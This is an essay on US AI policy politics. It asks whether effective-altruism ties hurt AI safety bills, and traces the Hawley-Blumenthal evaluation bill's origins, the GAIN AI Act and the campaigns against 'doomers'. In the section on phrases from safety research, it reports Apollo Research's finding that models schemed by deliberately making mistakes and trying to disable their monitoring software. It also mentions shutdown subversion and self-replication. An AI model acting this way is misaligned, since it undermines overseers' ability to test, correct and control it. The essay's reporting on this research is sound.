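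By December 2025 the split had reached the president's most loyal media. When word spread that Trump would sign an order allowing the federal government to punish states for their AI laws, podcasters who rarely criticize him turned on his adviser David Sacks, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025). Bannon told Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, that AI was "the central issue of our time". According to the same article, when the Vatican and Silicon Valley's "atheist, polyamorous 'rationalists'" worry about the same thing, it must be important. The rationalists are a community that overlaps heavily with effective altruism. The writer clearly finds them ridiculous but still counts their worry as a reason to take the subject seriously.

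Data centers brought in people with no interest in such debates. In Festus, Missouri, a town of about 14,000, the council approved a $6 billion data center, and a few weeks later residents voted out every incumbent up for reelection. Hawley opens his essay with this story. Weigel (2026), in *The year tech started losing*, says the backlash against such projects turned politicians of both parties into AI skeptics.

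Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (spring 2026) calls catastrophic risk "a very junior partner" in this coalition. It takes its example from the left, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction. Sanders spoke at length about human extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes and electricity bills. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused safety advocates of "coziness around AI development". This is a problem with the safety community's reputation, but it is almost the reverse of the toxic-brand charge, because Shakir thinks safety advocates are too friendly to the industry.

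Leicht also says in the ChinaTalk interview that the coalition's members want different and sometimes opposite things. Someone who fears for jobs may be content if companies keep their best systems in-house, but safety advocates worry most about those systems, because outsiders could steal them or developers could lose control of them.

The populist reading does not easily explain why the evaluation bill exists. Leicht argued in his essay on preemption that a politician mainly concerned about labor has no good reason to back a frontier safety measure when a narrower labor bill is available. Hawley's office lists six AI bills alongside his essay. The five besides the evaluation bill deal with children, electricity prices, layoffs, personal data and product liability, and none of those causes needed a definition of scheming. The timing also fits the reading poorly, because Hawley and Blumenthal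 proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023, about two years before Adam Raine died. Nor does an explanation based on the populist right cover Blumenthal, a Democrat, though he shares Hawley's distrust of large technology companies.

Populist motives could also lead a senator to the safety community's concerns. Transformer's essay on "normies" suggests that ordinary worries about job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance may put extinction risk on the agenda. If so, Hawley could have started by worrying about truck drivers and teenagers and come to take superintelligence seriously as well.

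### What each reading predicts

The table compares what one would expect to find under each reading. Where two readings lead to the same expectation, that kind of evidence cannot distinguish between them.

| Evidence | No-penalty reading | Unbranded reading | Populist reading | Cannot decide between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and sources | Safety terms used openly, with safety research as an acknowledged source | The same safety ideas, but no credit to the people who developed them | Mostly jobs, children and corporate power, with safety terms few or incidental | No-penalty and unbranded, on wording alone |
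| Sponsors' attitude to safety groups | Open cooperation | Private advice at most, and public distance | Little interest, since parents, unions and churches matter more | Unbranded and populist, if only public conduct is known |
| Opponents' arguments | Mostly cost, delay and competition with China | Mostly EA ties, including claims that EA money infiltrated the right | Mostly cost, delay and competition with China | No-penalty and populist |
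| The bills' progress | The evaluation bill does about as well as other bipartisan technology bills | The evaluation bill stalls where leaders decide, and the child safety bill moves | The evaluation bill stalls because few voters ask for it, and the child safety bill moves | Unbranded and populist |

More than one reading can be right, because they may describe different people. Hawley might have suffered no political harm from his bill while the White House rejected any memo it could trace to an EA funder. In that case, the sponsorship form of the charge would be false and the leadership form would be true.

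The evaluation bill's definitions of scheming and loss of control are evidence against a purely populist reading, since a senator who wanted only to punish technology companies could have written a much simpler bill. They don't help distinguish between the other two readings unless someone can establish where the language came from.

A bill's progress is probably the least useful evidence, though the most tempting. Most bills stall whatever their subject. Suppose the evaluation bill had a 95% chance of stalling under either the unbranded or the populist reading, and an 85% chance under the no-penalty reading. The likelihood ratio between the unbranded and populist readings is then 1. Between the unbranded and no-penalty readings it is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.1, which would move someone from even odds to a 53% chance that the label was to blame. These numbers are invented, but any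 plausible ones would give a similar result. Leicht also expected deadlock before the 2026 midterms for reasons unrelated to anyone's reputation. Democrats thought they could get better terms in the next Congress, and both parties were waiting to see how voters responded to AI as an issue.

A large bill that combined child protection with frontier safety would be a better test. Leicht predicted that industry lobbyists could not defeat such a bill but could get the frontier provisions removed one at a time. Both the unbranded and populist readings imply that those provisions would go first, so the negotiators' reasons for dropping them would help distinguish the two. Dropping a testing requirement because no senator would fight for it would support the populist reading, while dropping it after a campaign about who had paid for the idea would support the unbranded one.

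Frequent attacks on effective altruism don't prove that the label is toxic. Leicht's explanation of Sacks' behavior is that such attacks have no downside for the attacker. People will keep making attacks like that even if they do little harm. Evidence that the attacks work would have to come from their targets, such as a cosponsor who withdrew or an office that stopped taking meetings.

The most promising evidence is how the sponsors treat safety groups, because each reading implies something different. Public silence would not settle much, since a senator who was hiding his advisers would look the same as one who had never met them. Praise from the groups doesn't settle it either. MacKenzie spoke warmly to Woolf about Hawley's stand on state AI laws. After a member posted Hawley's conference speech on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter hoped for an alliance with him but conceded that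 he "may not be as tuned into AI X-risk as your typical EA". Both remarks show that people worried about AI wanted Hawley as an ally, but they don't show whether he was interested in an alliance.

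## Whether the sponsors drew on the safety community's work

Hawley and Blumenthal questioned three prominent figures in AI safety in 2023, two years before introducing the evaluation bill. One of the bill's definitions closely follows a sentence in a safety paper from December 2024. The safety community's ideas are almost certainly in the bill, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone from the community helped put them there.

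Shared vocabulary is usually weak evidence of influence, because a drafter can pick up a term from a newspaper. Public praise from a safety group is only slightly better, since groups also praise bills they had no part in. Testimony shows that a senator heard an argument, but the senator may have ignored it or already agreed. A staff member paid by a safety funder could have brought ideas directly into a draft. The best evidence would be a record of drafting help, such as an email containing proposed text or a sponsor's account of who advised on the bill.

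### The hearing of July 2023

In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The transcript of their July 25 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists three witnesses: Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who helped invent the methods behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell had spent a decade on what he calls the problem of control. He described it to the senators as the question of how people can keep power, forever, over machines that will become more powerful than they are (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

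Of the three, Amodei had the best-documented personal ties to effective altruism. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, who is married to Anthropic's president.

Amodei focused mostly on biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI models could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make such weapons, though unreliably. He expected models to fill in the remaining gaps within two or three years. He wanted every new model to "pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, including tests by outside evaluators and government security experts. He said any regulator would be "a rubber stamp" without good measurement, so he also asked for money to improve the tests.

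Bengio wanted the government to license the people and organizations that build powerful AI, allow independent audits, and restrict systems that posed unacceptable risks. He also proposed a network of secure, nonprofit laboratories in allied countries to work on defenses against a rogue AI. He thought the right regulation might make such an AI a hundred times less likely to appear, but didn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

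Russell called for a federal agency and a "kill switch" for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. He also wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. He argued that because a recall could put a company out of business, companies would have a strong reason to learn how their own systems worked.

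Amodei, who heads an AI company, proposed the plan closest to the senators' later evaluation bill. His plan was stricter on testing, since it would have required models to pass the tests, while the bill sets no pass mark.

At the hearing, Blumenthal compared Anthropic's biosecurity experts with another company's testers, who he said were graduate students, and asked Amodei whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that they needed a high level of expertise. The evaluation bill later required red teams "with expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". Blumenthal had evidently been thinking about testers' qualifications, though anyone designing a testing program might have added this requirement. He also mentioned that he and Amodei had discussed Anthropic's testing outside the hearing.

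The licensing idea did not begin with these witnesses. Blumenthal's opening remarks listed it among rules that he said were gaining support from both parties, and Russell described it as something the committee had already discussed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the same subcommittee for a licensing agency that May.

The two senators also took different things from the hearing. Blumenthal talked about human extinction, AI systems that resist being turned off, and AI that could design a pandemic virus by itself. He said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced such fears, and he called their views "objective, fact-based". Sponsors rarely acknowledge so directly where some of their worries came from.

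Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million for at least a tenth of the company. He then asked about AI chips made in Taiwan and about workers in Kenya who had screened violent material for ChatGPT at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. His office's account of the hearing, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions these subjects but not extinction or loss of control. At the hearing, though, he also asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Amodei again recommended testing, Russell recommended an agency with the power to remove dangerous systems from the market, and Bengio recommended heavy spending on safety.

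Safety advocates were pleased. One Effective Altruism Forum user planned to collect a handful of quotations about threats to humanity's survival from a Senate hearing and was surprised by how many there were (*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such threats, applauded the committee's choice of advisers (Aguirre 2023, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*).

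### From the framework to the bill

Hawley and Blumenthal published their framework for AI legislation on September 8, 2023, just over six weeks after the hearing. It would have required companies to get a license from an independent oversight body before developing advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To qualify, a company would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting "adverse incidents".

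The framework went well beyond catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*, a newsletter from that month, lists disclosure of training data, watermarks on AI output, a right to have a person review an AI's decision, and liability for harms such as deepfakes. The liability section built on a bill the senators had introduced that June to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects social media platforms.

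The subcommittee held a hearing on how to turn the framework into law four days after its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. The evaluation bill did not appear until September 2025, and it was much narrower than the framework.

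| Idea | Witnesses in July 2023 | Framework of September 2023 | Evaluation bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Bengio proposed it and Russell supported it | Required for advanced general-purpose models | The Energy Department would recommend licensing requirements to Congress |
| Testing before release | Amodei wanted models to have to pass | A condition of getting a license | Required, with no pass mark |
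| Reports of serious incidents | All three agreed when Blumenthal asked | A condition of getting a license | No separate duty to report, but the program would study how likely incidents are |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Russell called it an absolute right | Included | Left out |
| Liability for harm | Bengio wanted it as an incentive for safety | Included | Left out |
| Limits on exports | Amodei wanted to keep chips and models from hostile actors | Included | Left out |

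The senators kept the parts about testing the most powerful models and left out most of the consumer protections. Dropping the liability section suggests that Hawley's motive was not purely populist, but he and Blumenthal pursued some of the other ideas in separate bills, which partly explains why this one is narrower.

A safety researcher had promoted licensing privately before the framework appeared. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico describes as a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. He said he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final. Politico did not identify the staffers, so it is unclear whether Alstott reached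 the framework's authors.

Even if he did, Altman had made a similar case in public, and people worried about AI disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". Licensing had too many advocates for its inclusion in the framework to show which of them influenced it.

### Phrases from safety research

The bill's definition of scheming is the best evidence in its text that it drew on safety research. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Apollo gave models a goal and put them in situations where they would learn that their developers wanted something else. Five leading models schemed in at least some of the tests, for instance by deliberately making mistakes or trying to disable the software that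 monitored them.

The paper's abstract describes the concern as AI agents covertly pursuing the wrong goals, "hiding their true capabilities and objectives". The bill's definition of scheming includes "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". The two phrases differ only in the pronoun, and a lawyer defining deception from scratch would be unlikely to choose the same words.

Congressional drafters often copy existing text, and the evaluation bill's definition of artificial intelligence follows the one Congress enacted in 2020 almost word for word. They probably took the scheming phrase in a similar way, from the paper or from something that quoted it. If so, the bill used the safety community's work fairly literally, but the drafters need not have spoken to anyone at Apollo, since a staff member could have found the phrase in a news article or through a search.

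"Self-replication" also has a history in safety testing. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Researchers usually called this "autonomous replication", the term Amodei used at the July hearing. Blumenthal said "self-replication" when he asked Amodei about Anthropic's tests, and the bill uses the same term. Computer scientists have written for decades about programs that copy themselves, so the term is weaker evidence than the scheming phrase.

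Bengio warned the senators about "loss of control of superhuman AIs", and the bill refers to a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill also covers systems that subvert "shutdown mechanisms", a problem researchers had already studied. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three colleagues used game theory to work out when a machine would have a reason to let a person turn it off. They found that a machine uncertain about what people want has such a reason, because it can learn about its goal from the person's decision. The bill addresses the worry that motivated this research but contains none of the theory.

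Some of the evaluation bill's language may have come from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order covered models that could evade "human control or oversight" through deception, and the bill uses the same phrase in its definition of superintelligence. Because RAND had helped to draft the order, a Senate aide who copied from it could have used the safety community's work without knowing it.

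The bill's definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover ordinary faults, which suggests that no specialist reviewed the text closely. The bill also lists a model's "interface engine" among the materials developers may have to hand over, apparently a slip for "inference engine", the usual name for the software that runs a trained model. Drafters can ignore good advice, and errors can survive expert review, but both details are more likely if an aide who had read about AI safety wrote the text than if a safety group supplied it.

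### Praise from safety groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised the evaluation bill the week it came out. Its president, Brad Carson, called the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" in the group's statement (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). He argued that Congress had to get serious about federal oversight if AI could really supersede human intelligence, as its developers claimed.

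The MIRI author wrote on November 7, more than five weeks after the bill's introduction, that "overall, it looks great to me", and read the clause on nationalization as a sign that the drafters were taking superintelligence seriously. Someone who had worked on the bill would have had little need to infer this from the text, but the author was giving personal views and might not have known about a colleague's involvement.

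The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict safety laws, endorsed much of the senators' earlier framework in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (October 2023) and urged Congress to make it law. The center also proposed additions, several of which resemble parts of the evaluation bill. It wanted developers to assess their models for bioweapon design, "autonomous replication" and "strategic deception"; under the bill, the Energy Department would report on weaponization, self-replication and scheming. The center also wanted the definition of a high-risk model to keep up with more efficient algorithms, and the government to track advanced chips, and the bill requires the department's plan to deal with both.

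These similarities are weak evidence that the sponsors drew on the center's work, because the ideas weren't original to the center. It credited RAND with the case for tracking chips and pointed to Anthropic's policy as a way to account for efficiency. By 2025, anyone who read widely about AI policy would have come across all of these ideas.

None of this praise shows influence on the bills. ARI would almost certainly have welcomed a bill to test AI models for loss of control whether or not it had helped write it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also praised the 2023 framework, which is equally weak evidence that Microsoft wrote it.

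The support would be more informative if the sponsors had advertised it. Senators often quote friendly organizations when they announce a bill, which shows colleagues who supports it. The announcement from Senator Hawley's office quoted only Hawley and Blumenthal. Perhaps the senators preferred not to be associated with safety groups, or perhaps they had not asked any for a statement.

### Fellows and drafting help

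Blumenthal's office had a staff member with EA-linked funding when he and Hawley released their framework. Politico reported in October 2023 that one of his AI advisers was a fellow of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. The fellow came to the Senate directly from OpenAI. Federal law lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries, which appeals to offices that cannot afford technical experts. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group of fellows.

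Politico asked whether the fellow was helping with Blumenthal's licensing plans. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say, and replied that the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy". According to an Open Philanthropy web page, fellows would take part in "drafting legislation", so it would not be surprising if this one had.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 gives some support to each side. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued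 "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview.

If Horizon did not choose the offices, a senator already interested in advanced AI would have been more likely to take one of its fellows, so the fellowship might be a result of Blumenthal's interest rather than its cause. It also dates from two years before the evaluation bill, and nothing shows that the fellow was still there when the senators wrote it. The fellowship is fairly good evidence that someone with access to the safety community's ideas was close to the framework, but much weaker evidence about the bill.

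Politico named no Horizon fellow in Hawley's office, though it found fellows working for four other senators and on two congressional committees. Its article doesn't rule one out, and it can't show who worked for him in 2025. Hawley is the bill's lead sponsor, so the only known staff link is through his cosponsor.

No group appears to have said publicly that it helped draft the evaluation bill. That is only weak evidence that none did, because groups that do such work often promise to keep it private. In *Bill Endorsements*, for example, the Center for AI Policy offers to review draft AI legislation discreetly and suggest edits. The center ran out of money and stopped most of its work in June 2025, three months before the bill appeared, but it kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of important federal legislation. It could have commented privately on the Hawley-Blumenthal draft.

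The Center for AI Policy probably didn't supply the text of the evaluation bill, though. Its *Model Legislation* is a complete bill that the center offered to help others adapt. The April 2025 version relied on mandatory private audits and gave a new government office the power to block a release if an audit was inadequate. The evaluation bill has neither, and it puts its program in an existing department.

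### What the senators say about their motives

Hawley told the July 2023 hearing that his priorities for AI laws were "workers; kids; consumers; and national security". He described a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments in their own right, and called this concentration of power "the true nightmare". He said this more than two years before the conference speech in which he proposed inspecting frontier systems, so he did not adopt his hostility to large technology companies to sell the evaluation bill.

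Hawley's other bills from the same months have similar themes. In July 2025 he and Blumenthal proposed letting people sue AI companies that train models on their work without consent. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025) accuses AI companies of "robbing the American people blind". On September 30, the day after he introduced the evaluation bill, he joined the Democrat Dick Durbin on a bill to make AI companies liable for defective products. He compared a harmful chatbot to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).

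Blumenthal returns most often to Congress's failure to regulate social media. He told the hearing that lawmakers could not repeat that mistake, "which was to delay and disregard the dangers". Hawley agreed and said many of the companies were the same. Blumenthal also drew on his years as Connecticut's attorney general. He remembered that many consumers had ignored product recalls, so he wanted "a cop on the AI beat" with real enforcement powers. A former attorney general could arrive at the idea of testing dangerous products before sale without reading about superintelligence.

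Blumenthal's background in consumer protection explains the evaluation bill's structure better than its contents. A senator concerned with consumer protection has reason to want tests, disclosure and fines, but that concern doesn't give him a reason to ask whether a product might hide its abilities from testers or escape human control. Those questions came from people who study AI, several of whom Blumenthal had met.

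Neither senator's statement in the announcement of the bill mentioned superintelligence or loss of control. Blumenthal said that companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe", and listed threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. The memo the senators gave Axios did refer to "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries", so they were not hiding what was in the bill.

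The contrast with 2023, when Blumenthal spoke freely about extinction, might mean that he had become more careful by 2025, or that he wanted to match a Republican partner who cared more about jobs. Two short press quotes are too little evidence to settle this, and the senators' September 2026 letter about rogue AI agents suggests that any caution did not last.

### Romney's framework and Grassley's whistleblower bill

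Two other bipartisan efforts have clearer links to the safety community. In April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas joined the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King in proposing federal oversight of the most advanced AI models. Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. The framework would have required developers to guard against the use of their models in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. A federal body would have overseen the hardware, development and release of models above a high threshold.

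Romney had said publicly, seven months earlier, that testimony from Alstott and others had deepened his fear of AI. Alstott had focused on biological threats, which the framework lists first. This link between a safety expert and a Republican senator's proposal is better documented than any known for Hawley. Romney called AI a risk to "our humanity at large", but the framework dealt with people misusing AI and left out AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Its sponsors presented it as a matter of national security and competition with foreign adversaries.

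In December 2024 the four senators turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which the Center for AI Policy strongly endorsed. The center thought Romney's retirement had overshadowed the bill. Because he was retiring, Romney no longer had to worry about a Republican primary, so his example shows less about the safety label. Moran, who also sponsored the proposal, still had to worry about one.

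Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its cosponsors came from both parties and included Hawley. The bill would protect employees of AI companies from retaliation if they report security flaws, legal violations or serious dangers to the public. Grassley had promoted whistleblower protections for decades, and the National Whistleblower Center, which works across many industries, supported the bill. He therefore had good reasons to propose it even without any contact with AI safety advocates.

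Grassley's office published an endorsement from the Center for AI Policy, a group whose stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A House draft from June 2026 includes whistleblower protections from earlier bipartisan proposals, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The center lists seven bills, including Grassley's, whose sponsors published its endorsements. Six of them had a Republican as a lead sponsor, including Senators Shelley Moore Capito and Thom Tillis and Representative Jay Obernolte. This counts against the version of the toxic-brand charge that says politicians keep their distance from safety groups, which implies that Republicans would have left the center's name out of their announcements. But only Grassley's bill dates from 2025, and the center laid off most of its staff a month after he introduced it. The other six date from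 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration turned against the word "safety", and most of them proposed research, voluntary standards or better information.

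## How opponents have used the effective altruism label

If the effective altruism label is toxic in Washington, attaching it to a measure should scare off some supporters. Opponents tried this in 2025 and 2026, most directly against a bill by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, to restrict AI chip exports. No senator is known to have abandoned the bill because of the label, and several joined after opponents had used it. The bill still failed that year, but the chipmaker Nvidia had also lobbied heavily against it, and the White House opposed it.

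### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes this as an alleged shadow network of effective altruist billionaires, with Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried among its backers.

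Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has spent years mapping the groups that warn of an AI catastrophe. She lists hundreds that favor strict regulation or a moratorium, and traces much of their money to a few EA donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She puts the donors' combined spending at more than $1 billion.

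That total depends heavily on one organization. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, Weiss-Blatt explains that her two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, left out $665 million for the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gives about $1.2 billion or $1.5 billion, so the institute accounts for between 43% and 57% of the money. The total also covers research on the risk as well as campaigning about it, so it is a reasonable rough measure of the money the field has attracted but a poor measure of spending on changing public opinion.

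As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap can't show what one group of donors achieved. Safety donors had also spent most of their money on elite institutions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, they spent the previous decade trying to persuade those institutions and turned to the general public only recently. ControlAI, one of the more active groups, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, though one video it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million.

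The public's specific worries about AI are also a problem for Sacks. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. If EA money had created the distrust, existential risk should rank much higher. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular newsletter on EA, made a similar argument to Roytburg, who also quotes his view that the funding network is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

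Weiss-Blatt's claim that the movement is "top down" is better supported than the conclusion Sacks drew from it. A few donors did pay for much of the field, though the groups they funded disagree with one another about whether to halt AI development. But the movement could still be right about AI, and people who have never heard of it could distrust AI for their own reasons.

Sacks was explaining opinion polls rather than attacking a bill, so this episode isn't evidence of how senators react to the label. It may have affected the safety groups, though. A month earlier, he and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had separately suggested that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or on behalf of billionaires behind the scenes. Several groups called this an attempt to intimidate the industry's critics, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff,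 2025).

### Humans First

Critics of Humans First, a campaign for stricter AI laws, were more specific because they could name the people and money behind it. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reported that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving. Two months later they incorporated a companion organization for lobbying. The group presented itself as a movement of "everyday people", but staff of EA-aligned organizations filled most of its early Instagram account.

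The group then changed its politics. In March 2026 its meeting in a New York church hall brought together Joe Allen, of Steve Bannon's podcast, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had made his name in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later the group relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who had helped organize the rally beside the White House on January 6, 2021. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes this change and confirms that Humans First grew out of a Center for AI Safety project with early funding from Open Philanthropy.

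The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, called the group a vehicle for selling EA's agenda to conservatives, and Sacks promoted Schachtel's argument on X. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, added that the EA movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years and hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". That figure is several times larger than Weiss-Blatt's, probably because it includes general grantmaking and left-of-center causes that have little to do with AI.

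Kremer told the Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years and that Humans First had become independent before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. She had taken up the issue because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves. Her answer doesn't contradict the account of the group's founding, which seems well supported, because her critics were describing the group's origins and she was describing the organization she took over.

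Schachtel's claim that the campaign's real purpose was censorship is much weaker. He cites no proposal by Humans First to restrict what chatbots may say, and infers that aim mostly from how broadly the word "safety" can be interpreted. He also concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may be sincerely skeptical of AI. "The coalition's architects didn't build these views," he writes. "They harvested them." If so, EA money helped conservatives who already distrusted AI to organize, which is a common use of political money.

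On May 18, 2026, Humans First released a letter asking President Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. More than 60 of his supporters signed it, including Bannon. The letter goes further than the Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill, which requires testing but not approval. Schachtel's accusations were public by then, though some signers may have agreed before they heard them. The EA connection evidently did not keep prominent Trump supporters away. But Bannon doesn't have to win elections or raise money from technology investors, so he risked less than a senator would.

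The relaunch gives some support to the charge that the EA brand is toxic. According to the Dossier, the group's website does not mention its EA founders, and people who wanted to reach conservatives may well have judged that the connection would hurt them. Kremer's explanation for the change is that left and right "operate in completely different ways" and could not work in one organization. The two explanations could both be true.

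Critics have made the same kind of accusation against Republican state legislators. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that the advocacy group Encode AI gave $10,000 to the campaign of Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia days before he introduced a safety bill it supported. The article presents the donation as a scandal, but the donation is also evidence that at least one Republican was willing to take a safety group's money openly enough for a reporter to find it.

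### Nvidia and the GAIN AI Act

Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren filed their chip measure in early September 2025 as an amendment to the defense policy bill (Congressional Record, 2025). Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so senators often try to attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own.

The measure, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, would require chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before getting a license to sell them to China, Russia or certain other countries. If no American buyer wanted the chips, a chipmaker could export them, but not at a better price than it had offered Americans. Supporters argued that American companies were waiting months for chips. Nvidia denied that its sales to China affected supply at home, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI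 Act could mean for chip exports*.

Nvidia used the doomer label almost immediately. In a statement published on September 4 in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* (2025), the company attacked the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration export policy that Trump had scrapped, as "based on doomer science fiction". It also accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress" of trying to overturn Trump's AI plan. The science fiction phrase referred to Biden's rule, but Nvidia was warning that Banks's measure would bring back similar restrictions. In its wider lobbying campaign, Nvidia portrayed the measure itself as left-wing paranoia spread by doomers.

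The measure did have supporters with EA ties. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described it to Transformer as essentially "America First, for AI". MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* records that Americans for Responsible Innovation celebrated its passage in the Senate. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* says the group draws on EA-aligned donors.

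Banks had a more direct connection, because his office, like Blumenthal's, had hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute. During the fellowship, Banks's and Warren's offices drafted letters raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act. Horizon said that host offices entirely determined its fellows' work. The newspaper counted nine fellows that Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

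This doesn't prove that the fellow gave Banks the idea. Banks was already a leading China hawk in Congress, and many national security specialists with no interest in EA support export controls. But an opponent who wanted to call the GAIN AI Act an EA project could cite stronger evidence of a connection to EA than anyone has found for Hawley.

On September 9, five days after Nvidia's statement, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reported growing support for the measure. Tom Cotton, the third-ranking Senate Republican, endorsed it that month, according to a statement from Banks carried by Capitol Releases. Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it from the defense bill, but Roger Wicker, the Republican managing the bill, had included it in his own package of amendments, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI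 Act* (2025).

The Senate passed the defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on October 9. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) shows that the vote was on the whole bill. Senators could not vote against the chip measure without also rejecting a year's defense policy, so the 77 votes do not measure support for it. The Republicans managing the bill kept the measure in after both Nvidia and the president's adviser had asked them to remove it, which is more useful evidence of support.

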